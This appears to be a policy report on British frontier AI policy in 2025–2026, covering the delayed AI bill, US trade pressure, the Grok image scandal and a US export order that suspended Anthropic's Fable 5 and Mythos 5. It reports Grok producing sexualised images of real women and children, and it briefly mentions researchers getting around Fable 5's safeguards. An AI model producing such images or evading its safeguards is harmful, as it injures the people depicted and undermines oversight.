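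Matt Clifford had advised the prime minister on AI and written the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's growth plan of January 2025. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky research with public money, and intended to remain chair when he took a job at Anthropic dealing with governments. In *AI safety and ARIA governance*, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter of 4 September 2026, Onwurah called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest" and asked the AI minister what assessment the government had made before agreeing to it.

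Anthropic had said the two roles would not conflict, according to *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role* (Figueiredo, 2026). Clifford resigned from ARIA on 7 September, before the government's reply was due, and agreed to stay until November during the search for a successor. He said he did not want his new job to distract from the agency's work. Onwurah said that "questions remain", according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

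### Did Washington cause the delay?

The timing suggests that Britain delayed its AI bill to align with Washington. Kyle promised binding rules on 3 February, Vance gave his warning on 11 February, and by the end of the month Computing was reporting a delay for that reason. In March Onwurah said her committee had asked Vallance whether the lack of a bill was a response to criticism of Europe by Vance and Elon Musk, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* notes that the media placed the delay among several moves meant to please the new administration and avoid tariffs. Neither source adds much independent evidence to the press reports, because Onwurah was asking a question and the Queen Mary analysis was describing other people's explanations.

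Ministers said little about whether the American repeal had affected the bill, and Vallance neither confirmed nor denied it. He came closest to an answer when he told the committee that it was "pretty pointless ending up with completely bespoke regulation in one country". That is an argument for waiting to see what other countries do, though he mentioned working with both the European Union and the United States. His statement that there was "no Bill" is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because he renewed the commitment to legislate in the same session and there may never have been a finished draft to abandon.

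The delay may also have had domestic causes, including the government's priority of economic growth. Vallance told the committee, "If you over-regulate in fast-moving technologies, you kill them." This concern would explain dropping a heavy law better than dropping the one Kyle had described, which was supposed to leave the companies' obligations unchanged. The growth explanation is also hard to separate from the American one. Board Stewardship reported that ministers feared deterring technology investment, and many of the investors they hoped to attract were American.

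Parliamentary time was short too. Kyle's department spent the first half of 2025 getting its data bill through Parliament. He had complained in December that peers had tabled 230 amendments to it, and it became law only on 19 June, as Kyle (2025) told Onwurah in *Royal Assent of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The crowded timetable can explain why ministers did not introduce a second bill, but they could still have consulted on one, since a consultation takes up no time in Parliament. The government had accepted that AI needed its own legislation and said it would publish its proposals "shortly", according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

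Much of the dispute over the data bill was about whether AI companies could train models on copyrighted books, music and pictures without permission. In June Kyle offered a cross-party working group, and a report and economic assessment within nine months, according to a summary of Kyle (2025), in *Letter from the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*. Any AI bill introduced before then would have given the same peers another chance to force a decision on copyright. Nine months from royal assent was March 2026, which fits well with a bill planned for after May 2026. Copyright is therefore a good explanation for the second postponement, but a weaker one for the first, although the dispute had already begun by then.

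Finally, ministers did not seem to know what they wanted to regulate. Within about six months their target moved from the companies' existing promises to forms of AI that did not yet exist, and then to a general bill that included copyright. The question became harder in January, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. Kyle had promised to regulate "the handful", but Vallance said the model had shown that "more than a handful of companies" would build large language models. However, this uncertainty would also have been convenient for a government that wanted to delay for other reasons, and a consultation would have been the obvious way to resolve it.

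American policy was probably a major reason for the first postponement and a smaller one for the second. There is no public record of Washington asking Britain to drop the bill, so ministers seem to have acted on what they expected the Americans to do. Under a friendlier administration Labour might well have been late anyway, because of copyright and the data bill, but it would have had less reason to hold back the consultation. Neither legal reach nor missing capability explains the delay, because Parliament could have passed the modest bill Kyle described in December without Britain having a frontier model of its own.

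### The case for alignment

Supporters of staying close to Washington thought it was sensible policy, not a surrender. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, told the BBC that the refusal kept open "opportunities to work closely with our US partners", and questioned how the declaration's environmental aims would fit with the industry's need for energy.

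Vallance told the committee that countries' rules tend to diverge when a technology is new, but soon have to converge so that companies can develop products for an international market. A small market that writes its own rules early may have to rewrite them. Developers who resented a new law could also have stopped giving AISI the access they already gave voluntarily. Supporters of this caution could later point to a benefit, as cooperation between AISI and CAISI became part of a wider technology agreement between the two governments, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom.

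Vallance's argument for common rules could just as well have justified matching the European Union's rules for frontier developers more closely, since the EU already had an AI law in force. He said that Britain was working with both the United States and the EU, but the two were moving apart. No British law could have suited both, and postponing the bill meant that ministers did not have to choose between them.

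## May 2025 to spring 2026: trade deals and American pressure on British digital rules

At the Paris summit, Vance had complained about foreign technology rules in general terms. Ten days later, on 21 February 2025, Trump signed a memorandum under which the United States would investigate foreign taxes and regulations that it thought discriminated against American companies, and respond with tariffs, according to Kirkwood (2026) in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*.

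Washington objected most to Britain's digital services tax, which falls mainly on large American internet companies, and to the Online Safety Act. Neither was written for frontier models, but both affected AI policy because in September 2025 the two governments made their cooperation on AI depend on progress in wider trade talks, and three months later Washington suspended that cooperation over those talks.

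### How Washington could apply pressure

Tariffs on goods such as cars or whisky are useful against a technology rule because they hurt companies with no connection to the rule, and those companies then complain to British ministers.

American law gives the president several ways to impose tariffs without a new act of Congress. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative investigate a foreign practice that burdens American commerce and then retaliate against it.

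The threat of such action can be enough to change even domestic policy in Britain. In December 2025 the United States agreed to exempt British medicines from Section 232 tariffs, and to hold off Section 301 action over British drug pricing for the rest of Trump's term, according to IBFD's *United States to Remove Tariffs on UK Pharmaceuticals*. In return, after an American demand, Britain agreed that the National Health Service would pay more for new medicines.

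Visa bans are easier for Washington to use because they don't disrupt trade. In May 2025 the State Department announced a policy of refusing visas to foreigners it held responsible for censoring Americans. That December it applied the policy to five Europeans, including two British campaigners against online hate and disinformation, Imran Ahmed and Clare Melford. Neither was an official, but the policy also covers officials, so in principle it could apply to the staff of a British regulator.

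Companies can announce investments when a government wants good news and pause them later. They do not need to threaten anyone, because ministers who have publicly celebrated a project already have a reason to keep its backer happy.

### The two deals of 2025

On 8 May 2025 Britain and the United States announced the Economic Prosperity Deal. The United States cut its tariff on the first 100,000 British cars each year from 27.5% to 10%, and Britain allowed in more American beef and ethanol. The deal is not legally binding, and it left much to be settled later, including steel and digital trade. It set no rules for frontier AI and did not change the digital services tax.

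Britain was the first country to reach such an agreement in principle, but implementation was slow and talks on steel stalled, according to ARY News' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain*.

The Technology Prosperity Deal followed on 18 September, during Trump's state visit. It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. It is a memorandum of understanding that creates no legal obligations and commits neither government to any spending. Either side can end it by giving notice, and if they cannot agree on an end date, it lapses after 180 days.

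On AI, the two governments said they intended to:

- run joint research programmes and share some computing time for science
- promote exports of American and British chips, data centres and models
- advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks"
- have AISI and CAISI work on measurement and standards, study the most advanced models and exchange staff.

The clause on the two institutes gives Britain no right to see an American model before release. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) describes the deal as one that "strengthens and refocuses" their partnership, wording that fits the institutes' recent removal of "safety" from their names. Opponents of a strict British AI law could quote the line about "pro-innovation" policy frameworks, but Sunak had used that slogan long before Trump returned to office, and the phrase is too vague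 to rule out any particular bill.

Under Section III of the text published by the White House, which covers how the deal would operate, the memorandum takes effect "alongside substantive progress" in carrying out the May trade deal. Either government could therefore hold up joint work on AI because it was unhappy with progress on beef or steel. In practice the clause was much more useful to Washington, because Britain wanted the technology deal more and had more trouble with American tariffs.

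*U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025), published by the law firm Hogan Lovells the day after the signing, raised the questions of who would control the infrastructure and the models, and whether a "kill switch" might dictate their use. Nine months later, an American order took two Anthropic models offline.

### What became of the £31 billion

Companies announced investment in Britain totalling £31 billion alongside the deal. They included Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, according to TechInformed. TechRepublic's *US Puts £31B Tech Deal With UK on Hold* reports that Microsoft promised £22 billion and Google £5 billion, so the two accounted for almost nine-tenths of the total. The pledges are not part of the memorandum, and the memorandum gives Britain no claim against a company that withdraws its pledge.

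The most publicised project was Stargate UK, a plan by OpenAI, Nvidia and the British data centre company Nscale to run OpenAI's models on computers in Britain. It was to use several sites, including Cobalt Park in the new AI Growth Zone in north-east England. OpenAI's commitment was weaker than the publicity suggested, because it promised only to consider buying the use of the computers. In *Introducing Stargate UK*, the company said it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 graphics processors, the chips that AI runs on, in the first quarter of 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later.

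OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026. It said it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). In July the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before announcing the project. *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) adds that an earlier investigation had found a scaffolding yard and no evidence of construction where a supercomputer was supposed to go.

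Microsoft's largest British project also ran into trouble. Microsoft had planned to fund what would have been the country's largest supercomputer, with more than 23,000 Nvidia processors, at a £2 billion data centre that Nscale was to build in Loughton, Essex. In March 2026 Nscale still expected to have the site running that year. *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Microsoft withdrew after Nscale learned that it would not get a grid connection until the 2030s. Microsoft confirmed its withdrawal on 19 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026). Nscale says it still intends to build and is looking for other power sources.

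Some of the investment was real. Google opened a data centre at Waltham Cross, in Hertfordshire, in the week of the state visit, but it had announced the project in January 2024, so the technology deal did not bring it about. Microsoft's pledge runs to 2028 and includes $15 billion of capital spending. The Loughton supercomputer was only one part of that pledge, and much of the rest may still arrive.

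The evidence suggests that Microsoft withdrew from Loughton because the data centre lacked electricity, which Nscale called a "London-wide grid issue", rather than because of British regulation. The competition regulator did propose tougher oversight of Microsoft in the same month, but the lack of electricity was reason enough to leave. Ingham notes that Microsoft and Nscale are still working together in Norway, Portugal and the United States, under agreements worth $44 billion.

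OpenAI's reasons for pausing Stargate UK are harder to judge. It cited both regulation and energy. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* took the complaint about regulation to be mainly about copyright, but suggested that wider uncertainties may have driven the decision. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was also cutting back ambitious spending plans before an expected stock market listing. A company in that position would rather blame British rules and electricity prices than its own budget. Britain had no frontier AI law for OpenAI to object to, so the pause is poor evidence that such a law would lose the country a data centre.

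### The suspension of December 2025

Washington suspended the technology deal after less than three months. British officials confirmed on 15 December that the suspension had happened the week before, according to Michael West Media's *US suspends technology deal with Britain* (2025), which relayed a Financial Times report. China Daily's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025) noted that the American statement cited Section III.

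Newspapers differed on what had gone wrong. The Financial Times emphasised British rules on food and industrial goods. The New York Times, which broke the story, named the digital services tax, online safety rules and food standards. Both may be right, since American negotiators were pressing Britain on all of these subjects. None of the reports mentions a complaint about British AI policy, but AI cooperation was something Britain valued and Washington could withhold.

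The timing suggests that the digital tax contributed to the suspension. City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move* reports that the chancellor had just confirmed Britain would keep the tax. A British official described the suspension to the paper as "hardball negotiating" and said, "We'll stand our ground." Ministers insisted that they would not negotiate away digital regulation or the tax.

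Britain had already made a concession on food by lowering its tariffs on American beef in the May deal. But it had kept the standards that exclude hormone-treated meat, in line with Labour's manifesto promise not to weaken farming standards.

The suspension probably did little immediate damage to model testing. The memorandum says that it does not affect existing agreements, and neither the institutes' arrangement of April 2024 nor the access that companies gave voluntarily depended on it. But Fattahi (2025), in *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, argued that the episode exposed the fragility of trying to attract American investment while keeping regulatory autonomy, especially when Britain relied on American companies for computing.

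Talks restarted in February 2026, the Financial Times reported, but the two sides remained deadlocked over the tax and online safety. In late October Kirkwood still described the deal as partly revived and its future as uncertain.

### The digital services tax

Britain introduced its digital services tax in April 2020. It takes 2% of the revenue that search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users, and applies only to groups with more than £500 million of such revenue worldwide, more than £25 million of it from British users. It raises about £800 million a year.

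The British government argued that these companies made money from British users while paying tax on the profits elsewhere. Washington argues that the tax's thresholds catch mostly American companies. This is true, but the thresholds don't mention nationality, and American companies dominate these markets. Several other European countries have similar taxes.

Sylhet Mirror's *US puts £31bn tech ‘prosperity deal’ with Britain on ice*, citing the Guardian, reports that during the trade talks of spring 2025 the British government drew up proposals to spread the tax across more companies, so that American companies would pay less but the total would not fall. The government did not adopt the proposals. This shows that ministers were willing to consider changing a tax because of American pressure, but could get a trade deal without doing so.

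The threats then grew. In April 2026 Trump said he might "impose a big tariff on the UK" over the tax (Lacey, 2026, *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*). In June, a day after the European Union ratified its own trade deal with the United States, he threatened a 100% tariff on any country with such a tax (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). A signed agreement therefore did not prevent new demands.

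By August Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister, and his government said it was willing to discuss the tax. Ventura (2026), in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, called this a concession and reported an American warning that the threat was "not a bluff". The concession may have been smaller than it sounded. Politico reported that Britain would replace the tax with "a global solution" once there was one, which had been the position of British governments since they introduced the tax.

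In a letter of 21 September, which appears in Tax Justice UK's *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026), a group of civil society organisations urged Burnham's government instead to keep the digital services tax and extend it to AI companies. The tax currently covers Google's search engine but not a subscription to ChatGPT. Extending it would bring frontier developers directly into the dispute.

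In late October the tax was still in place and the 100% tariff was still a threat. Britain has the legal power to tax these companies and has done so for six years, so the only constraint here is how the United States might retaliate.

### Online safety and Grok

The Online Safety Act requires social networks and search engines to deal with illegal content, and Ofcom has been able to enforce those duties since March 2025. American officials and Republican politicians object that the Act lets a British regulator punish American companies for speech that is legal in the United States. During the trade talks, British officials promised to review the Act's enforcement, but the government did not repeal or suspend any of it.

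Britain's digital rules were already hard to enforce against companies with nothing to lose there. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court, and it refused to pay.

X, Elon Musk's social network, was a far bigger target. In late December 2025 its users began asking Grok, the chatbot built into the site, to alter photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results publicly, often in reply to the women. Some of the pictures were of children. In January the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces child abuse images, said it had found criminal images of girls on a dark web forum whose users claimed to have made them with Grok.

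Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. It could act because the Online Safety Act covers sites that let users share content with one another, as X does. If Ofcom found a breach, it could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to order internet providers to block the site. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said the government would support Ofcom if it sought a block.

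The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 included a provision making it a crime to create or request an intimate image of an adult without their consent, but ministers had still not brought it into force seven months after royal assent. On 12 January Kendall announced that they would, and the offence took effect on 6 February.

Musk accused the government of wanting an excuse for censorship. Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, said Washington would not rule out any response if Britain banned X, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of Congress, threatened legislation to sanction Britain. But David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, said after meeting Vance that the vice president had agreed the images were unacceptable.

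X made two concessions. On 9 January it limited Grok's image generation on the site to paying subscribers. Downing Street said this merely turned an unlawful feature into a premium service. On 14 January X said it would stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, and would block users from generating such pictures in countries where they were illegal. Ofcom welcomed the change and kept its investigation open.

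The affair also showed why the Online Safety Act's gap on chatbots mattered, since Ofcom said it could not investigate images made in the separate Grok app. In February Starmer promised to bring all chatbots under the illegal content rules. His promise led to a power in section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act that has not yet been used.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has since presented the confrontation as proof that Britain can hold its position. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he said he was proud "to stand up to the richest man in the world" and to have had the British position "upheld in practice". He did not name Musk, X or Grok, but the reference is clear.

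The claim is mostly fair. Ministers publicly backed their regulator while American officials were warning them not to, and the company changed its product within days. But Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok altogether, and California's attorney general opened an investigation on the day X announced its main change, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the result was due to Britain. "Upheld in practice" is also generous, because in the following weeks Reuters journalists still got Grok to produce sexualised pictures of people who they said had not consented.

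### What this implies for frontier AI rules

Britain gave way in some of these disputes and not in others.

| British measure | American objection | British decision | Result by late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital services tax | It discriminates against American companies | Kept the tax, then agreed to discuss it | Tax in force; tariff threat remains |
| Online Safety Act | It restricts speech and burdens American platforms | Kept the law, but promised to review enforcement | Law in force; talks stalled |
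| Action over Grok's images | A ban on X would attack free speech | Investigated X and brought a new offence into force | X restricted the feature |
| Food standards | They keep out American farm products | Kept the standards, but cut tariffs on beef | Standards in force; dispute unresolved |
| Low medicine prices | They leave American patients to pay for research | Agreed to pay more | Exemption from American drug tariffs |

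Except on medicines, Britain mostly kept rules that it already had, but American pressure is likely to have more effect on laws that it has not yet passed, such as a frontier AI law. Ministers could keep the digital services tax by doing nothing, and repealing it would have cost £800 million a year and looked like surrender. To pass an AI bill, they have to act. If they quietly postpone it, as they did twice in 2025, few voters notice and Washington has nothing to object to.

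The Grok case was also unusually favourable to the government. The victims were identifiable and anyone could see the images. Hardly any British politician wanted to defend the images, and apparently even Vance did not. The dangers that AISI tests for, such as help with biological weapons, have mostly not happened yet, and the evidence for them is often secret. A minister would find it much harder to justify a higher tariff to a car manufacturer over a test result that the public cannot see.

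X could also satisfy Britain by switching off one feature for British users, without changing much elsewhere. But if Britain made pre-release testing compulsory, a developer that objected could only comply or keep the model out of Britain.

The government also did not rely on X for anything as important as early access to frontier models. A minister who threatened OpenAI, Anthropic or Google with a fine of 10% of its revenue would be threatening a partner, and the first consequence might be that AISI lost early access to that company's models.

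Still, ministers can overestimate how much Britain would lose by acting. Trump repeatedly threatened Britain with a tariff over the digital services tax, but had not imposed it by late October. Washington did carry out its threat to the technology deal, but the deal contained few firm commitments to lose. Much of the investment ministers were anxious to protect has stalled anyway because there is not enough electricity.

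## June 2026: the American order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

The disputes over tax and online safety put pressure on British ministers but did not interrupt anyone's use of AI. An American order in June 2026 did, although it targeted an American company, not Britain.

### Who had Mythos in the spring

Anthropic introduced Mythos in April 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that Anthropic did not sell it to the public. Instead, it gave selected companies and agencies a preview through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that people have argued ever since about who should have access.

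AISI tested Mythos, and its access is the best documented of any British body's. British banks seem to have had less access. Haunted Lighthouse (2026) reported in May that the first group given access consisted of American businesses such as Microsoft, Apple and JP Morgan, and that the Trump administration had stopped Anthropic from extending access to British banks. Haunted Lighthouse is a small personal website, so its report alone is weak evidence of an American intervention. Access was widening by early June. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) described a growing list of financial firms with Mythos, though these were not necessarily British.

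On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on sale to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only about 50 trusted organisations could use it, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. AISI had examined both before release.

### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 pm Washington time (10:21 pm in London) on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. It said the company now needed a Commerce Department licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. It also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

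Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, says that the order covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The order made no exception for allies. It followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, a weakness that Anthropic considered minor.

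In Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, an American official said that the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and sent the letter when that failed. Neither of Anthropic's main statements on the order mentions such a request, and the company called the affair a misunderstanding. If the official was right, Washington began by asking a developer to cooperate, as British ministers usually do, but it had, or at least claimed, a legal power to fall back on.

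The letter, which required one company to obtain a licence, also seemed inconsistent with the administration's own policy. Ten days earlier, on 2 June, Trump had signed an executive order that invited developers to submit new models for voluntary testing and, as Axios noted, expressly avoided a licensing system.

Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, including Americans, but kept its older models available. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

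An online service can usually tell roughly where a user is, but location doesn't reliably show citizenship. The order covered a British engineer in California on a work visa, but not an American colleague in the same office. Many people also use a model without dealing with its developer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that companies build models into their internal tools, products and autonomous agents. Anthropic then receives requests from a customer's software and may know nothing about the person who made them. To comply with the order while serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to begin, on a Friday evening, getting proof of citizenship through thousands of other companies.

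### How the models came back

Anthropic met Commerce officials the following Monday, and on 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. The letter let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The exemption also covered those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but it did not extend to Fable 5. The partners Anthropic reconnected were all American organisations.

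On 30 June Lutnick lifted the restrictions on both models. A licence was "no longer required for the export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of either, according to the letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
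| 9–12 June | The public | About 50 trusted organisations |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Approved American organisations |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved American organisations, with wider access under discussion |

SC Magazine UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* reported that Fable 5 returned with a system for verifying nationality. Anthropic's account mentions no such system, and the company had no obvious reason to build one because the licence requirement no longer applied.

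Lutnick lifted the controls in exchange for promises from Anthropic. The company agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and fix them, and to help write standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic's published list also includes earlier access for American officials to important new models and their safeguards, Anthropic staff to work alongside government testers, and a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing and research. Some of this continued work already under way. In the list, Anthropic offered nothing similar to Britain or any other ally. Its commitments strengthened Washington's claim to see new models first, which led to the dispute with Britain in September.

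### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could threaten American security. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. Lutnick cited a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

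Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS usually publishes a list of controlled items that any exporter can check. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the letter as a regular tool of the bureau. The letter is fast because BIS does not have to write a general rule, and it does not restrict competitors with similar products.

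The regulation that Lutnick cited as the basis for the letter covers the risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for this concern. But it found no precedent for using the regulation to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, which is how British users lost access to the models.

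The order also had to treat the use of a model as an export. American law already does something similar with technical knowledge. If a company in Texas shows controlled blueprints to a French engineer, the regulations count this as a "deemed export" to France because the engineer can take the knowledge home, even if the blueprints never leave the building.

This reasoning is harder to apply to Fable 5. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer and never sees the model's parameters, design or code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that BIS did not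 yet have that power.

Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to rely on the danger of distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. A foreign laboratory could copy some of Fable 5's abilities this way without obtaining its parameters, and Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of distilling its models. But the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner a finished computer program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It would be odd to treat distillation more strictly. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another argument, that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. However, the letter restricted the models themselves and did not specify which controlled items they might help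 someone make.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also questioned the procedure. In a letter on 18 June, they asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the Act's process for consulting other agencies and notifying the public (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not conducted a review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

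Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed much of the reason for a court to rule on it. Even a strong legal case would have done little for British customers in the short run, because Anthropic obeyed the order the same evening despite disagreeing with it, and a lawsuit can easily take longer than a model stays at the frontier.

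### The effect on British users

*What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) called the practical disruption in Britain "minimal" because Fable 5 had been available for only a few days. Customers could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous leading model, or use a competitor's.

Some reports made the disruption sound much worse. According to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work and suddenly lost it. The article names none of them, and few hospitals could have come to depend on a model that had been out for only three days.

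A more believable problem affected companies that had set their software to use Anthropic's latest model automatically. Mayur Upadhyaya, the chief executive of APIContext, told SC Magazine UK that when the model disappeared, automated processes at many organisations stopped instead of switching to another model. His evidence was a conversation with the British manager of a large cloud company, so it is weak evidence of how many organisations were affected. It does show that a company can come to depend on a new model within days without anyone deciding that it should.

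Mythos 5 had far fewer users, but those outside the United States waited longer for it. American organisations began to get it back on 26 June. On 30 June Anthropic was still discussing with the government whether its international partners could have access. Any British company among them had to defend its systems without a tool that American competitors were already getting back.

### What British ministers did

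Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House to exempt Britain. The Next Web reported that a source close to Trump had told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption.

The refusal may be weaker evidence of Britain's standing in Washington than it seems. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* mentions reports that the administration had not meant to target Britain or Europe, and wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models completely while officials assessed them. If so, exempting Britain would have defeated the order's purpose, because Anthropic would have had to switch the models back on.

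Starmer was also expected to raise the matter with Trump at that week's G7 summit in Évian, France. European leaders met Trump and several AI companies there, but RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that they did not discuss the order. The summit produced little more than general remarks about working together.

In the House of Lords on 16 June, Baroness Kidron asked whether dependence on American companies in health, education and security had created a critical vulnerability. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, pointed to AISI's early access to the models and to £1.6 billion of investment in British AI, according to Hansard. Computer Weekly observed that she did not directly address the question about national security.

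Another peer said that Anthropic had released Fable 5 even though AISI had already found weaknesses in it, and asked ministers to give the institute legal power to delay or prevent such launches. Lloyd replied that existing regulators were best placed to judge the risks in their own sectors. This was the government's usual answer, but it did not address the peer's point, because no sector regulator decides whether a general-purpose model goes on sale.

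Such a power also would not have let ministers bring Fable 5 back after the 12th, although it could have kept the model off the British market in early June. They had no legal means of restoring it, and Britain had no comparable model of its own to offer instead. Narayan and Kyle, by then business secretary, said the episode showed the need for more British technology.

### AISI's access during the shutdown

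Lloyd told the Lords that AISI had tested both models before their launch, but she did not say whether it could still use them. It probably could not, because the order used a legal definition of a foreign person that includes organisations as well as individuals, and AISI belongs to a foreign government. Chatham House counts safety institutes outside the United States among those that lost access. The Stack's *Anthropic forced to switch off new models by abrupt export control* quotes Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, as saying that AISI "cannot help Anthropic" fix the weaknesses during the ban. Commerce could have granted AISI a licence, but nothing suggests that it did. AISI could use Fable 5 again from 1 July, like any other customer.

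The order therefore shut out one of the few teams with experience of testing these models' safeguards, when the American government was worried about those safeguards. CAISI tested both the original safeguards and the improved ones that Anthropic built during the shutdown. The cooperation agreements between the two institutes gave AISI no right to take part.

### Could Washington cut off only foreigners?

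Some people took comfort in how hard the order was to apply. Because Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, the order angered American customers as well. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, at companies including Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift it. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (Cody, 2026) argued that the reversal showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while comparable models remained available elsewhere. If that is right, sharing a product with millions of Americans gives British users some protection.

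But the Americans' loss of access may not have been a mistake. According to Key, Shakeel Hashim, the editor of the AI publication Transformer, argued that officials knew the order would take the models off the market for everyone. This fits City AM's account of the administration's aims. If the administration wanted a complete shutdown, the outcome would not convince it that banning only foreigners is impossible.

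Anthropic's difficulty was also largely that it had so little time. With several months' notice, a developer could ask users for identity documents, as banks do, and require business customers to check their own staff. That would be expensive and unpopular, and plenty of people would get around it. A ban on a whole country would be simpler to enforce, because the developer could block connections from that country and close the accounts of companies based there. American developers already decline to serve some countries, including China. A determined person in Britain could disguise their location, but a British bank or hospital could hardly run its services that way.

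On 26 June, approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 while foreign organisations waited. This partial return is the best evidence that the US government can separate American customers from foreign ones. Mythos 5 had few customers and Anthropic knew who they all were, so officials could approve a list of organisations without checking each user's nationality. They also let those organisations' foreign employees use the model.

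British users of popular models are therefore less likely to lose access than users of restricted ones. The restricted models are often the most capable, and they matter most to AISI and to the people who defend banks and power networks. As developers release more of their best models only to selected customers, American officials will find it easier to exclude foreigners.

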